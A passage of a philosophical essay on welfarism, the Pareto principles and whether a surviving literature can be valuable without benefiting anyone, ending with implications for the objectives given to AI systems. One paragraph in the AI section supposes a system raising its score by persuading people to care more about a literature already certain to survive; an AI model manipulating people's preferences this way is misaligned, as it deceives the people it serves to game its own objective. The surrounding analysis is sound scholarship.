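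The cycle depends on which preferences we count. If we look only at each man's own life, both are better off when Lewd reads the book than when Prude does. Weak Pareto is then consistent with liberty, and the ranking from best to worst is that Lewd reads it, nobody reads it, and Prude reads it. As with x and y+, the preference and well-being versions of weak Pareto rank the same pair of states in opposite orders.

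One reply is that a liberal should let the two men make a deal. Prude may read whatever he likes, so he may also agree to read this book if Lewd doesn't. Chang's theory of waivable rights treats the case this way. This is a good reason not to stop them, but it doesn't show that the result is better, just as the duellists' agreement didn't show that a duel was better.

Adding a taste for liberty doesn't reliably remove the conflict either. If both men disliked it by 1 unit when Prude read a book he didn't enjoy, their utilities would be (−3, 2) when Prude reads and (−4, 1) when Lewd reads, so both would still prefer that Prude read it. The dislike would have to exceed 2 units before both preferred that Lewd read it. Kornhauser used Sen's example to make the general point against Kaplow and Shavell, who accepted it and said they had never claimed otherwise.

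### Leaving some preferences out

Harsanyi believed that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for him, but he excluded from social utility any preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thought utilitarian morality rests on good will towards other people, which can't oblige us to help one person hurt another. If we treat Lewd's wish to corrupt Prude as malice and leave it out, Lewd no longer prefers Prude's reading to his own. The two men then disagree, so weak Pareto doesn't apply and the cycle disappears.

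In the 1970s the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed leaving out much more, namely all external preferences, which are about what other people should get. He distinguished these from personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim vote for the pool because they admire athletes. If their votes count, each swimmer benefits from her admirers' preferences as well as her own. Dworkin considered this a form of double counting that denies people equal treatment, even when the external preference is kind.

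His test would presumably also exclude the two people's concern for the literature, since they want nothing from it for themselves. Excluding that concern avoids the double counting in the absorption reply, but it also means giving up the reply. Another drawback is that the test would exclude a mother's hopes for her children, which are external preferences too.

Whichever preferences we leave out, the resulting rule will violate weak Pareto over people's actual preferences. Suppose two rivals can each have the other humiliated in public. Being humiliated lowers a person's utility by 2 units, and watching the rival's humiliation raises it by 3. Both therefore prefer mutual humiliation, which gives each of them 1, to peace, which gives each of them 0. With the malicious pleasure removed, mutual humiliation gives each of them −2, so Harsanyi's rule ranks peace first, although both prefer mutual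 humiliation.

Kaplow and Shavell's proof shows why this problem is general. Filtering depends on where a utility comes from, so two states can give everyone the same actual utilities but different filtered ones. A continuous rule that ranks one of these states above the other violates weak Pareto over actual preferences.

Giving less weight to a person is different from filtering her preferences. Kaplow and Shavell say that, formally, their framework would let an evaluator give Jill less weight because her preferences are objectionable. Farber reads them as stricter, because they also assume that it doesn't matter who has which utility. He concludes that Hitler's preferences would have to count as much as Mother Teresa's. But a sum that gives Jill a small positive weight still rises whenever everyone gets more of what they want, so it respects unanimity. The small weight applies to all her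 preferences, so the sum still counts her malice a little and gives too little weight to her ordinary interests.

A welfarist who filters preferences can't object to F simply because it sometimes overrides what everybody wants, since her own rule does too. She can still say that she overrides preferences for the sake of the people who hold them. When she ranks Lewd reading the book above Prude reading it, each man's own life goes better in the state she prefers. But she has to appeal to well-being to defend this distinction between her rule and F.

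### Broome's principle of personal good

In *Modern utilitarianism*, Broome breaks traditional utilitarianism into four claims: (1) we should do whatever has the best consequences; (2) the goodness of a state of affairs is its goodness for people; (3) its goodness for people is their total well-being; and (4) well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. He calls the second claim the principle of personal good and includes the good of animals in it. Someone can accept this principle without being a utilitarian or a hedonist.

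In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, Broome gives the principle a more exact form, which combines Pareto indifference and strong Pareto, with utility as a measure of how good a state is for a person. It follows from the single-society theorem that anyone who accepts the principle and has a transitive ranking must rank states by people's good alone. Preferences then matter as evidence of what is good for people, or because getting what one wants is part of a good life. (Broome warns that the principle captures the concern to make people better off poorly when an act changes who exists, because adding happy people can increase total well-being without benefiting anyone who would have existed anyway. With a fixed list of people, this doesn't arise.)

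The principle gives no support to the duel, since the two men's confidence doesn't make it good for both of them. It also ranks Lewd reading the book above Prude reading it, without a special rule for meddlesome wishes. Malicious pleasure remains a hard case, because theorists of well-being must decide whether it is good for the person who feels it. If it is, the principle ranks the rivals' mutual humiliation above peace.

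A defender of the principle can no longer appeal to consent by saying that she only wants to give people what they ask for, because she prefers y+ when both people ask for x. She can leave the decision to them and still hold that they are choosing the worse state, since y+ is better for each of them.

The evaluator with F has to reject the principle. She may take the fact that both people want the literature saved as some evidence that it is worth saving. But neither person's life goes better in x, so if all three are right to prefer x, a state can be better without being better for anyone.

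## Whether something can be better without being better for anyone

Many people think it makes no sense to call a state better if it isn't better for anyone. They ask what is good about the survival of the literature if nobody gains from it. The theorems prove only that someone who values the literature for its own sake can't consistently hold certain other beliefs, and she needs some further reason to decide which belief to give up.

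### Value for someone

The usual argument for Pareto indifference has three steps:

1. Whatever is valuable is valuable for someone.
2. So one state is better than another only if it is better for someone.
3. So two states in which everyone is equally well off are equally good.

The second step is Goodin's condition, which Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider a strong argument for welfarism. But the "empty gestures" it rules out include some that harm everybody and some that harm nobody, and these are very different. If the evaluator picks x over y, she saves the literature and harms nobody, since both people have 10 units either way. If she picks x over y+, each person loses half a unit. Goodin's condition rules out both preferences directly, so anyone who accepts it can reject F without a theorem.

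The first step of the argument could mean either that nothing has value unless there are minds to appreciate it, or that nothing has value unless it benefits someone. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick began from the first idea, which is weaker. He thought no one would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. A lover of literature can agree, since a text that nobody could ever read is hardly literature. But it doesn't follow that literature is valuable only to the extent that it improves somebody's life. Sidgwick went on to claim that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only for the sake of happiness or "the Perfection or Excellence of human existence", but such excellence might include having produced a great literature.

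The second step depends on the stronger meaning, that something has value only if it benefits someone. The philosopher Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, thinks people accept this claim because they confuse theories of self-interest, which are about what is good for a person, with theories of outcomes, which are about what makes one outcome better than another. He grants that human nature and what has moral value are probably connected in some essential way, but asks why the connection has to be one of benefit.

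Temkin illustrates the difference with two cases about desires. In the first, Parfit's, you meet a stranger with a fatal disease and strongly want him to recover. Years later, when you have forgotten him, he does. It is hard to believe that his recovery makes your life go better. In the second, Jean strongly wants certain graves to be well tended and has a much weaker desire for some sun-tan oil. Liz can satisfy either desire equally easily. Temkin expects most people to say that the outcome is better if she tends the graves, although only the oil would improve Jean's own life. A welfarist can reply that Liz would be respecting Jean's wishes, which is a good way to treat someone whether or not the outcome is better. I find that reply plausible, but it explains the case only if we already think that an outcome can't be better without being better for someone.

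Calling it an "empty gesture" to save a literature that benefits nobody also begs the question. The gesture is empty if benefit is the only point of doing anything, which a holist, someone who gives weight to a holistic term, denies. Still, the first step has some support that doesn't beg the question. Health, friendship and freedom are good for people, and when we imagine them doing nothing for anyone, most of their value seems to disappear too. A medicine that cures no one isn't worth making. These cases support the general claim, but one convincing exception would refute it.

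### Moore's unseen world

The most famous proposed example of something better without being better for anyone comes from G. E. Moore. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he replies to Sidgwick by imagining two worlds. One contains everything we most admire on earth, such as mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, arranged so that nothing clashes. The other is "simply one heap of filth". Nobody has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody will enjoy the first or be disgusted by the second. Moore still thinks it better that the beautiful world should exist, and thinks we would have a duty to produce it if we could do nothing better.

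The Pareto conditions don't strictly apply to Moore's worlds, because they have no people. Blackorby and Bossert, for example, assume a society of at least two. But Moore also says that beauty contributes something to the goodness of the whole however many people there are. So we can give our two people 10 units each in both states and add an unreachable planet to their universe, beautiful in one state and foul in the other. If Moore is right, the first state is better, but Pareto indifference implies that the two are equally good.

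It is less clear whether Moore must also reject weak Pareto. He says that in our present state the pursuit of beauty for its own sake must always be postponed to any greater good that is equally attainable. Later in the book, in the chapter "The Ideal", he agrees with Sidgwick that the value of unseen beauty is "so small as to be negligible" beside the value of being conscious of beauty. If he means that unseen beauty only breaks ties, he can keep weak Pareto and give up continuity. If he means that it has a tiny value, say a thousandth of a unit, then he would prefer the beautiful planet to a gain of less than half a thousandth for each person. Either way, his example gives little support to an evaluator who thinks a literature is worth two units.

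A welfarist can also doubt the intuition itself. To compare the two worlds we have to picture them, and picturing a landscape is very close to looking at it. Our preference may therefore come from imagining ourselves there, even though Moore tells us not to. The same may be true of the manuscripts in a sealed vault, because it is hard to think of them without imagining somebody opening it. This makes Moore's example a weak basis for rejecting a principle that works well elsewhere, though it doesn't show that he is wrong.

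In another of Moore's cases, a single person spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company, but none of it is real. Moore judges this universe "greatly inferior" to one in which everything exists as the person believes, partly because the scenery and company would be good in themselves, and partly just because the person's belief is false. Suppose that only the scenery differs, so that both universes contain the same people. If well-being depends only on experience, the person is equally well off in both, and Moore's judgement contradicts Pareto indifference. It would also contradict weak Pareto if he still preferred the real scenery when the illusion was slightly more pleasant. A welfarist can naturally reply that living in an illusion is worse for the person who lives in it. It is harder to claim that a foul planet beyond the reach of any telescope makes our own lives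 worse.

### Saints and sinners

Temkin aims at the general principle, which he calls the Slogan: one situation can't be worse or better than another if there is no one for whom it is worse or better. In his main example, there are two possible afterlives. These numbers fit his description:

| Afterlife | Each saint | Each sinner |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 12 |
| B+ | 10.5 | 12.5 |

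In Temkin's example, everyone in outcome A fares as well as they deserve. In outcome B, the saints fare as well as they do in A, but the sinners fare better than the saints. Strong Pareto ranks B above A. Temkin ranks A above B because he thinks that mass murderers should not fare better than saints. Weak Pareto doesn't rank A and B, since the saints gain nothing, but Temkin's reasoning seems to apply equally to B+, where everyone is better off than in A and the sinners still fare better than the saints. His example therefore threatens weak Pareto too, even when the gains are not tiny.

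Broome replies that B may be worse, but only because it is worse for the saints. They deserve more than the sinners, so if they get less they suffer an injustice, and suffering an injustice is bad for a person. If that harm is 1 unit, the saints really have 9 in B, and the Pareto conditions no longer rank B above A.

Temkin finds this unconvincing. He doubts that the saints' lives would really be worse if they lived in a separate heaven and knew nothing about the sinners, or if they knew and were glad for them, as saints would be. He also supposes that the saints have 10 in B even after we subtract any harm the injustice does them. Broome's principle of personal good then makes B better than A, but Temkin still thinks it is worse. Broome could reply that this counts the injustice twice. Temkin admits that the charge has some plausibility, but he can't see how to reconcile it with the admission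 that the saints are victims and end up below the sinners.

He then considers a world that contains only sinners, who get what they deserve in one state and a saint's reward in the other. Everyone is better off in the second state, and it is hard to believe that an undeserved reward is bad for the person who receives it. Temkin thinks the second state is nevertheless worse with regard to justice. Broome answers that desert is comparative. Sinners should do worse than saints, but where there are no saints, nobody suffers an injustice if the sinners do well. Temkin replies that our ideas about punishment aren't purely comparative. On Broome's view, as long as decent citizens do proportionately better than thugs, it makes no difference to justice whether they all have great lives or wretched ones.

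I think Temkin has the stronger position in this exchange about desert, but his last case proves less than it seems to. He reads the Slogan strongly, as the claim that a situation can't be worse *in any respect* unless it is worse for someone in some respect. If the sinners' world is worse with regard to justice but better overall, it refutes that claim but not weak Pareto or Goodin's condition, because both are about which state is better overall. Only the cases with saints challenge those conditions. Broome finds the principle more convincing than these counterexamples, while Temkin finds the counterexamples more convincing.

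Even if Temkin is right, desert is a poor model for the value of the literature. An injustice involves particular people who get more or less than they should, given what they have done. Someone can accept that these facts matter and still insist that every value concerns how individuals are treated. Temkin's example removes a general reason for dismissing the holist, but it gives her no reason to think that the literature is valuable.

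Ramsay (2005) defends the Slogan in *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan*, arguing that we can understand freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights in person-affecting terms, though not equality of outcome. If being free is part of a good life, then a loss of freedom is worse for the person who loses it, whatever she feels about it. Temkin had anticipated this kind of defence and thinks it saves the Slogan "only by robbing it of its teeth". If the list of things that are good for people can be extended in this way, anyone can protect an ideal from the Slogan by adding it to the list.

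The lover of literature could likewise claim that having a living literary heritage makes each person's life 1 unit better, even if that person never reads any of it. State x would then give (11, 11), and both people would be worse off in y+, with 10.5 each, so her view would no longer conflict with the Pareto conditions. But she would have to believe that the poems improve the life of someone who neither reads nor cares about them, which seems less plausible than her original view that the poems matter in themselves.

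### Goods that people can only have together

Unlike health or rice, a language can't benefit one person alone. The philosopher Charles Taylor emphasized this point in his essay "Irreducibly Social Goods". According to *Charles Taylor's langue parole and Alasdair MacIntyre's networks of giving and receiving*, he argues that we can't fully describe some goods by reference to particular individuals, but only by reference to several people together. He contrasts them with what economists call public goods. A flood barrier is a public good because it protects everyone behind it at once, but it would protect a single resident just as well. A conversation requires at least two people, and a language requires many more.

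Suppose our two people would each gain 3 units from talking to each other in the old language, but neither would gain anything from knowing it alone.

| Who speaks the language | Utilities |
|---|---|
| Nobody | (10, 10) |
| Person 1 only | (10, 10) |
| Person 2 only | (10, 10) |
| Both | (13, 13) |

We can't say how much of the 6 units comes from person 1's knowledge and how much from person 2's. Taylor is right that this good belongs to the two of them together. A welfarist can accept this, because she needs to know only how well off each person is, not how much of the benefit each person caused. Everyone is better off when both speak the language, so weak Pareto favours that state. None of the theorems requires one person's utility to be independent of what others do.

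The Pareto conditions are compatible with the view that a culture is part of what makes certain lives possible, and not just a tool for producing welfare. A follower of Taylor might raise this view as an objection, since we would happily replace a tool such as a flood barrier with something cheaper that kept the water out, whereas nobody can be a great sonneteer where there are no sonnets. This is a good objection to a crude view of culture. But if the sonneteer's life is better because it belongs to a tradition, her utility is higher, whether the tradition caused the improvement or is part of it.

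Some goods, such as a language, can be had only in common, but this doesn't conflict with Pareto indifference or weak Pareto. A conflict arises when we claim that such a good makes a state better even after we have counted everything it does for every person. One can hold this view about a language, but it needs an argument beyond the fact that language is social.

One could also keep the idea that value is always value for someone by counting a whole people as someone. The community that speaks the language would then have its own utility, as its members do. If it fares better in x than in y+, weak Pareto doesn't rank y+ above x, because not everyone is better off in y+. This view is consistent, but its defender has to explain how the community can fare better in x when none of its members does. If she just means that its literature survives, the community's utility is the holistic term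 under another name.

### The price of a holistic good

A holist who accepts continuity has to say that some states are better even though everyone in them is slightly worse off. Egalitarians have faced a similar complaint for decades, called the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, then in a world where half the people are blind, blinding everybody else would apparently improve the world in one respect, though it would help no one. Many people find that suggestion abominable. Temkin accepts that the all-blind world is better with regard to equality, but thinks it is much worse overall, because "Equality is not all that matters."

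The holist can't answer so easily. Suppose a sighted person has 10 units and a blind person 5, and the evaluator from earlier adds up utilities and subtracts half the gap between them. She gives the half-blind world 15 − 2.5 = 12.5 and the all-blind world 10. Blinding the sighted person removes the penalty of 2.5 but lowers the total by 5. With two people, an evaluator who subtracts less than the whole gap never prefers levelling down overall. One who subtracts one and a half times the gap gives the half-blind world only 7.5, and she would prefer both people to be blind even if each then had only 4.9 units.

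An egalitarian can therefore give equality a weight that never conflicts with the Pareto principle, because a gap in welfare can't close unless somebody's welfare changes. Any positive weight on the literature's survival can conflict with it, because the literature can survive or disappear while everyone's welfare stays the same. The egalitarian says that levelling down is better in one respect, but a holist with a continuous ranking has to say that a small sacrifice of welfare for the literature is better overall.

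If all value is value for someone, the size of the sacrifice doesn't matter, because a state that is even slightly worse for everyone and better for nobody can't be better overall. But that premise is in dispute. The levelling-down objection gets much of its force from the example of people losing their sight, and two people having half a sack less rice is far less shocking. Someone who rejects the Slogan can therefore treat the size of the loss as relevant, as it is in any other trade-off.

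The holist can also explain why weak Pareto looked undeniable. Nearly everyone believes that making people better off is an improvement if nothing else of value is lost. F is consistent with that belief, but weak Pareto goes further, because it applies no matter what else is lost. In the examples that make it attractive, there is usually nothing else to lose. I think this is the holist's best reply. It means that our confidence in the ordinary cases doesn't automatically carry over to hers, though it doesn't show that she is right about the literature.

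However, small losses add up. Suppose there are ten literatures, each worth 2 units to the evaluator and none of any use to anyone. If all ten survive and both people have 10 units of welfare, her total is 40. If all ten disappear and both people have 19.9, it is 39.8. So she would rather leave them with about half the welfare they could have had, which is the kind of loss that makes levelling down so hard to accept. She can avoid this by capping the combined value of everything that benefits nobody. With a cap of 2 units, she never overrides a common gain of more than one unit each. But once the first literature is safe, she has no reason to give up anything for the other nine.

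### When choices change who exists

All these comparisons assume that the same people exist in every state, but large decisions change who exists. Temkin retells a case from Parfit in which a generation that is moderately well off chooses between two policies. It can have children at once and use up its resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. Suppose its members now have 10 units each.

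| Policy | Parents | Children born early | Children born later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live for today | 11 | 6 | – |
| Take care of tomorrow | 9.5 | – | 9.5 |

Most people think the generation should wait. Yet living for today seems to be worse for nobody. The parents gain from it. Their children have lives worth living and wouldn't have existed if their parents had waited, because a child conceived years later comes from a different egg and sperm and is a different person. The children who would have been born later never exist, and it is hard to see how not conceiving someone could harm her. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. If we accept these claims about identity and harm, the Slogan implies that living for today can't be worse, so Temkin concludes that we must reject the Slogan or limit its scope.

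Some defenders limit this claim to choices that don't affect who comes to exist. The Pareto conditions already have that limit. Each child in the table has a utility under only one of the policies, so the conditions don't favour either policy. They would favour living for today if we consulted only the people who exist under both policies, since all the parents prefer it, but that would leave out the children, whose lives are at stake.

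Consulting only those people can also produce cycles. Take three states with two people each:

- In the first, Ann has 10 and Beth has 9.
- In the second, Beth has 10 and Carl has 9.
- In the third, Carl has 10 and Ann has 9.

Beth is the only person who exists in both the first state and the second, and she is better off in the second. Carl is better off in the third than in the second, and Ann is better off in the first than in the third. If we compare each pair of states by the one person who exists in both, the rankings form a cycle. In a later book, *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin argued that a narrow person-affecting principle gives us reason to doubt that "better than" is transitive. Ross (2015) replies in *Rethinking the person-affecting principle* that each of Temkin's versions of the principle faces serious problems, and proposes an alternative in the same spirit. The dispute matters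 for the case against holistic goods because the proof that Pareto indifference implies welfarism needs transitivity. Person-affecting grounds for defending Pareto indifference may also weaken the case for transitivity.

As Parfit emphasised, our choices can very easily affect who exists in the further future. A law on schooling or a new railway changes who meets whom and when they have children, and after a few generations hardly anyone alive would have existed without it. So if a country is deciding whether to spend a century reviving its language, the Pareto conditions do not cover most of the people whose lives the decision will shape.

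The holist has less freedom than it seems to let the literature count in such choices, even though doing so would apparently override no one. Suppose a rescue programme saves the literature and leads to the birth of person 3. Without the programme, person 4 is born instead. In a third possible outcome, the programme goes ahead and person 3 is born, but the archive later burns down without anybody noticing.

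| Outcome | People | Utilities | Literature | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 1, 2 and 3 | (10, 10, 10) | survives | 32 |
| No rescue | 1, 2 and 4 | (10, 10, 11) | lost | 31 |
| Rescue, then fire | 1, 2 and 3 | (10, 10, 10) | lost | 30 |

No Pareto condition ranks the first outcome against the second. But the first and third have the same people with the same utilities, so they are equally good by Pareto indifference. By transitivity, they must both be better than the second, both be worse, or both be equal to it. F ranks the second between them, which is inconsistent with this. The evaluator can still prefer the rescue to no rescue, but not because it saves the literature. She can avoid this conclusion only if she never has to consider a state like the third, which is hard to rule out because fires are ordinary events.

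The Pareto conditions leave open how to compare different people, and different numbers of people. If the numbers are equal, impartiality is an obvious starting point. Under Blackorby and Bossert's anonymity condition, two lists of utilities for a fixed society are equally good if one is a rearrangement of the other. We can extend this to different people by requiring that two states be equally good if they contain the same number of people and the same utilities in some order, whoever the people are. Ann, Beth and Carl's three states are then equally good, which removes the cycle. If the parents in Parfit's case had 10 under both policies, impartiality and strong Pareto would together imply that having the later children is better, because a list of 10 and 9.5 is better than a list of 10 and 6. With the actual numbers, the parents lose 1.5 units by waiting, so we also need a rule for trading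 one group's losses against another's gains. If the groups are equally large, a utilitarian would wait, since 9.5 and 9.5 add up to 19, and 11 and 6 to only 17.

Another possibility is a wide person-affecting principle, which compares outcomes by how much each benefits people, whoever they turn out to be, rather than by whether particular people are better or worse off. This keeps some of the idea that value is value for someone, but it requires treating existence itself as a possible benefit. Temkin questions that principle too in *Egalitarianism Defended*.

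When two states contain different numbers of people, neither impartiality nor unanimity is enough to rank them. Suppose we can add a third person with 4 units of utility to a society where two people have 10 each, without affecting them. Parfit asked why it would be bad that such people are alive, if their lives are worth living and they affect no one else. Adding her is better according to total utilitarianism, because the total rises from 20 to 24, but worse according to average utilitarianism, because the average falls from 10 to 8. A third rule subtracts a fixed amount from each person's utility before adding up, so a new life improves a state only if its utility exceeds that amount. If we subtract 5, the score falls from 10 to 9, so adding her is worse under this rule too.

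The choice between these rules has much larger consequences for a civilization than any weight given to its literature. If a civilization whose members are at 10 units each continues with ten thousand more people at 10, rather than dying out painlessly, the total is 100,000 units higher. Under the rule that subtracts 5 for each person, the difference is 50,000, and the average is the same either way. All three rules use only the number of people and how well off they are.

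## What follows for the objectives given to AI systems

Designers who let an AI system make decisions that affect many people must choose an alignment target, the standard by which they intend the system to rank outcomes. They may write it down or train the system to learn it from examples. If the target ranks every pair of possible states and is transitive, it is a social ordering, and the theorems apply to it as they do to the views of a planner or a philosopher. A designer who thinks a literature matters apart from anyone's welfare could use F as her target, but she would then face the same conflict with unanimity.

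### The result for an alignment target

Suppose the target gives a holistic good its own weight and trades it off continuously against ordinary goods. Then there are two possible states such that everyone is better off in one of them and the target ranks the other higher. Kaplow and Shavell's proof shows this under four conditions:

- The same people exist in all the states, and each of them has a utility function.
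- There are two states in which everyone has the same utility, and the target ranks one above the other because only that one contains the holistic good.
- Everyone wants more of some finely divisible good.
- If the target ranks one state above another, it still does so when everyone in the lower state gets a small enough extra amount of that good.

The target's ranking doesn't have to be complete or transitive. The general theorem uses those conditions only to show that any non-welfarist ordering contains a pair of states like x and y, and a holistic term with its own weight provides such a pair directly. If the target ranks lotteries by expected value and everyone accepts the probabilities, the divisible good is also unnecessary, as long as everybody strictly prefers some lottery to another.

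How the term got into the target also makes no difference. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) makes this point about a related group of theorems. Training on human feedback doesn't avoid them if the trained network still gives a complete ranking, and the people giving feedback run into the same contradictions as they judge successive pairs of options.

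### How much welfare the term can override

With n people and a weight of h on the literature, the target is

F = U1 + U2 + … + Un + hL.

If each person would be d units better off without the literature, losing it raises total utility by nd and changes F by nd − h. F therefore ranks keeping the literature above losing it whenever each person's gain is less than h/n. In the original example h and n were both 2, so the limit was one unit each. F gives the same ranking when the gains are unequal, provided they add up to less than h.

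To get a sense of the amounts, suppose that eight billion people each live for 80 years and that welfare is proportional to lifespan.

| Weight of the literature | Most that people can lose in total | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|
| The lifetime welfare of 1,000 people | 80,000 years | about 5 minutes |
| 1% of everyone's welfare | 6.4 billion years | about 10 months |

If the weight h is fixed, the welfare each person can lose for the sake of the literature, h/n, shrinks as the population grows. A designer who doesn't want the literature to become trivial next to billions of people might therefore set h at 1% of total welfare. But h/n is then 1% of average welfare at any population size, so to keep the literature, the system forgoes any change that would benefit everyone equally by less than that amount.

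A percentage of welfare makes sense only if the welfare scale has a non-arbitrary zero. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities don't have one, so adding 100 to everyone's numbers would raise h without changing anyone's life. Stating the weight as a trade, such as a number of years of life, is safer.

### Harsanyi's theorem and coherent extrapolated volition

People who worried about advanced AI were already using Harsanyi's theorem in the early 2010s. Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed that a powerful AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Alex Mennen applies the weak Pareto version of the theorem to this proposal and concludes that the AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities.

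Mennen considers the objection that an AI's preference about something no person cares about would harm nobody, and replies that this is true only if the preference does no more than break ties. A preference with any weight in the AI's utility function will, on this argument, override people's unanimous preference in some cases. Mennen uses the same reasoning against a separate term for equality, and advises designers to leave out anything else they wanted to add to the sum of people's utilities.

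The theorem proves that an AI that maximises anything else will override some unanimous preference. The greatest loss depends on h, and in the first row of the table it is five minutes per person, so the theorem doesn't justify the word "horribly" in Mennen's warning that "something will go horribly wrong".

One commenter on the post pointed out that Mennen had assumed a fixed population with fixed preferences, and Mennen added this to the post. Another described two agents, one of whom gets 1 unit of utility if 90% of the universe becomes paperclips and the other if 90% becomes staples. If they fight for control, each has a 30% chance of winning. A coin toss for control gives both of them better odds than a fight, but handing the universe to either one leaves the other worse off than fighting would. An AI that must not make anyone worse off than they would be without it therefore has to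 rank the coin toss above both certain outcomes, which no expected utility maximiser can do. Like Diamond's example of the medicine, this is a reason to doubt the expected utility axioms. It doesn't support the literature's argument, because the two agents' interests are still all that counts.

The post is part of a wider discussion of plans for an AI that takes its goal from the whole of humanity. One participant in the comments on the LessWrong post *a problem shared by many different alignment targets* calls these plans "Multi Person Sovereign AI" proposals and argues that analysing them is important. If such an AI gets its goal only from people's wishes, a body of literature counts towards that goal only if somebody wants it to survive.

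### Whether the conflict would ever arise

One commenter asked Mennen how likely the AI was to face such a conflict and how much would be lost if it did. Someone conceded in reply that the AI might never face one but said that nobody could rely on this. The likelihood and the loss both depend on which options are feasible.

If the system can move welfare between people at no cost, F conflicts with the Pareto principle whenever the term for the literature changes the decision under F, because the welfare used up in saving the literature could instead be shared so that everyone gains.

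Without such transfers, the term can change decisions and never conflict with unanimity. Suppose there are only two options, p and q, and h is 2:

| Option | Utilities | Literature | U1 + U2 | F | 2U1 + U2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | (10, 14) | lost | 24 | 24 | 34 |
| q | (12, 11) | survives | 23 | 25 | 35 |

F chooses q, which a utilitarian would not. The two people have opposite interests, so F can't override a preference they share, even if the options include lotteries over p and q. The formula 2U1 + U2 ranks these lotteries exactly as F does, so nobody watching the system choose among them could tell whether it valued the literature or counted person 1 twice.

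Harsanyi's theorem generalizes this. If the target ranks all lotteries over a set of feasible options and never places one below another that is no better for anyone, then some weighted sum of people's utilities gives the same ranking. So a designer who says the conflict will never arise implies that the non-welfare term does nothing that different weights on people couldn't do.

A result of Nascimento's gives the size of the largest violation of unanimity in the cases in between. For a given set of options, it equals the smallest variation in the extra term that any choice of weights on people can achieve. The violation can't exceed h, but it can be much smaller, and it is zero with p and q.

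Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) note in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that agreement on a comparison becomes less likely as more people judge it, as happens when AI systems serve more people. But greater capability can make agreement more likely, because a system that plans well will find more ways to compensate losers, and each of these can turn a disputed option into one that everybody prefers.

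### What each design gives up

The next table compares six designs in the original case, where neither of the two people cares about the literature. The system has two options each time. In option x, the literature survives and both people have 10 units. The columns show what would happen to the two people if the literature disappeared.

| Design | No change | Both gain 0.5 | Both gain 990 | One gains 2.4, the other loses 1 |
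|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | indifferent | lets it go | lets it go | lets it go |
| Weighted term, h = 2 | saves it | saves it | lets it go | saves it |
| Tie-breaker | saves it | lets it go | lets it go | lets it go |
| Absolute priority | saves it | saves it | saves it | saves it |
| Right that people can waive unanimously | saves it | lets it go | lets it go | saves it |
| Facts that only set weights | indifferent | lets it go | lets it go | depends on the weights |

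The first design protects a literature only as far as people care about it or benefit from it. If a system can influence what people want and counts their concern for the literature as part of their utility, it can raise its score by persuading them to care more about something that is already certain to survive. Mennen fixes the population and its preferences partly to avoid such incentives, but a target with fixed preferences leaves out whatever later generations come to value.

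The weighted term lets the designer see in advance the most that people could lose. But she has to choose h, and the theorems don't help her with that.

Exact ties are rare, so a designer might try to make a tie-breaker more useful by treating two totals as tied when they differ by less than some tolerance, say half a unit, and saving the literature in those cases. If the literature's fate is the same in both options, the system picks the higher total. This rule is F with h set at 0.5, so it gives the literature a weight again instead of using it only to break ties. In a population of two, it saves the literature even when losing it would make each person better off by less than a quarter of a unit.

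Absolute priority fails in the opposite way, since the system would refuse 990 units for each person. The problem is worse under risk, because almost any action slightly changes the chance that a literature survives, and a system that put this chance first would hardly consider welfare at all. If the designer instead forbade only actions that carry more than a 1% risk of losing the literature, the system could still take a hundred independent actions that each carry a 1% risk, which would leave the literature only a 37% chance of surviving.

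A designer could also restrict what the system does instead of how it ranks states, for example by forbidding it to destroy the last copy of any text. Such a rule is compatible with welfarism, as is a refusal to break a promise. The system would still have to reject an option that everyone preferred if reaching it required destroying a last copy. It would also have no reason to rescue a text that was decaying from other causes.

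Chang's waivable right, in the fifth row, protects the option F recommends as long as somebody insists on it, and in a population of millions somebody nearly always will. But a capable system can look for a package of benefits that wins over every objector, and the protection weakens as the system gets better at finding one.

In the last row, the literature would survive only if person 2's utility counted more than 2.4 times as much as person 1's. A historical wrong might justify such a weight, but the survival of the literature can't, because it depends on which option is chosen. A very powerful system could affect most facts except those about the past, so as systems become more powerful, fewer facts could justify a weight. The choice of facts is also open to abuse. Peitler and Schlag make a similar complaint about a 2019 proposal by Yves Sprumont, in which social preferences depend on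 a reference set of relevant outcomes. They say that unless something restricts that set, a planner can justify nearly any decision by choosing the set to suit it.

### Leaving comparisons open

Eckersley would avoid a complete ranking. He starts from a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that any complete ranking of populations implies at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. One of them, "Anti-Dominance", is that a population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier. A target with a weighted holistic term implies this conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of the six into an AI system while people disagree so much about them. His theorems concern welfare, though he expects goods such as freedom, knowledge and fairness to cause similar problems.

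He suggests that the system should treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable, or assign probabilities to different rankings. For the first approach, he proves that leaving one comparison open is never enough when several principles together produce a cycle, because the other comparisons imply a ranking for it by transitivity.

In the earlier cycle, F ranked x above w and w above y+, but both people preferred y+ to x. If the system always follows unanimous preferences, it has to leave w unranked against both x and y+. It therefore can't rank w above y+, even though the literature is lost in both and F and the utilitarian agree on that ranking.

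The system must still do something when it faces incomparable options. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, choosing at random and asking a human supervisor, but considers none of them ideal. If the system asks the two people in the example, they will consult only their own interests. A supervisor who wanted to give the literature some weight would have to decide how much, which is the question the designer left open.

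### Rewards learned from people's comparisons

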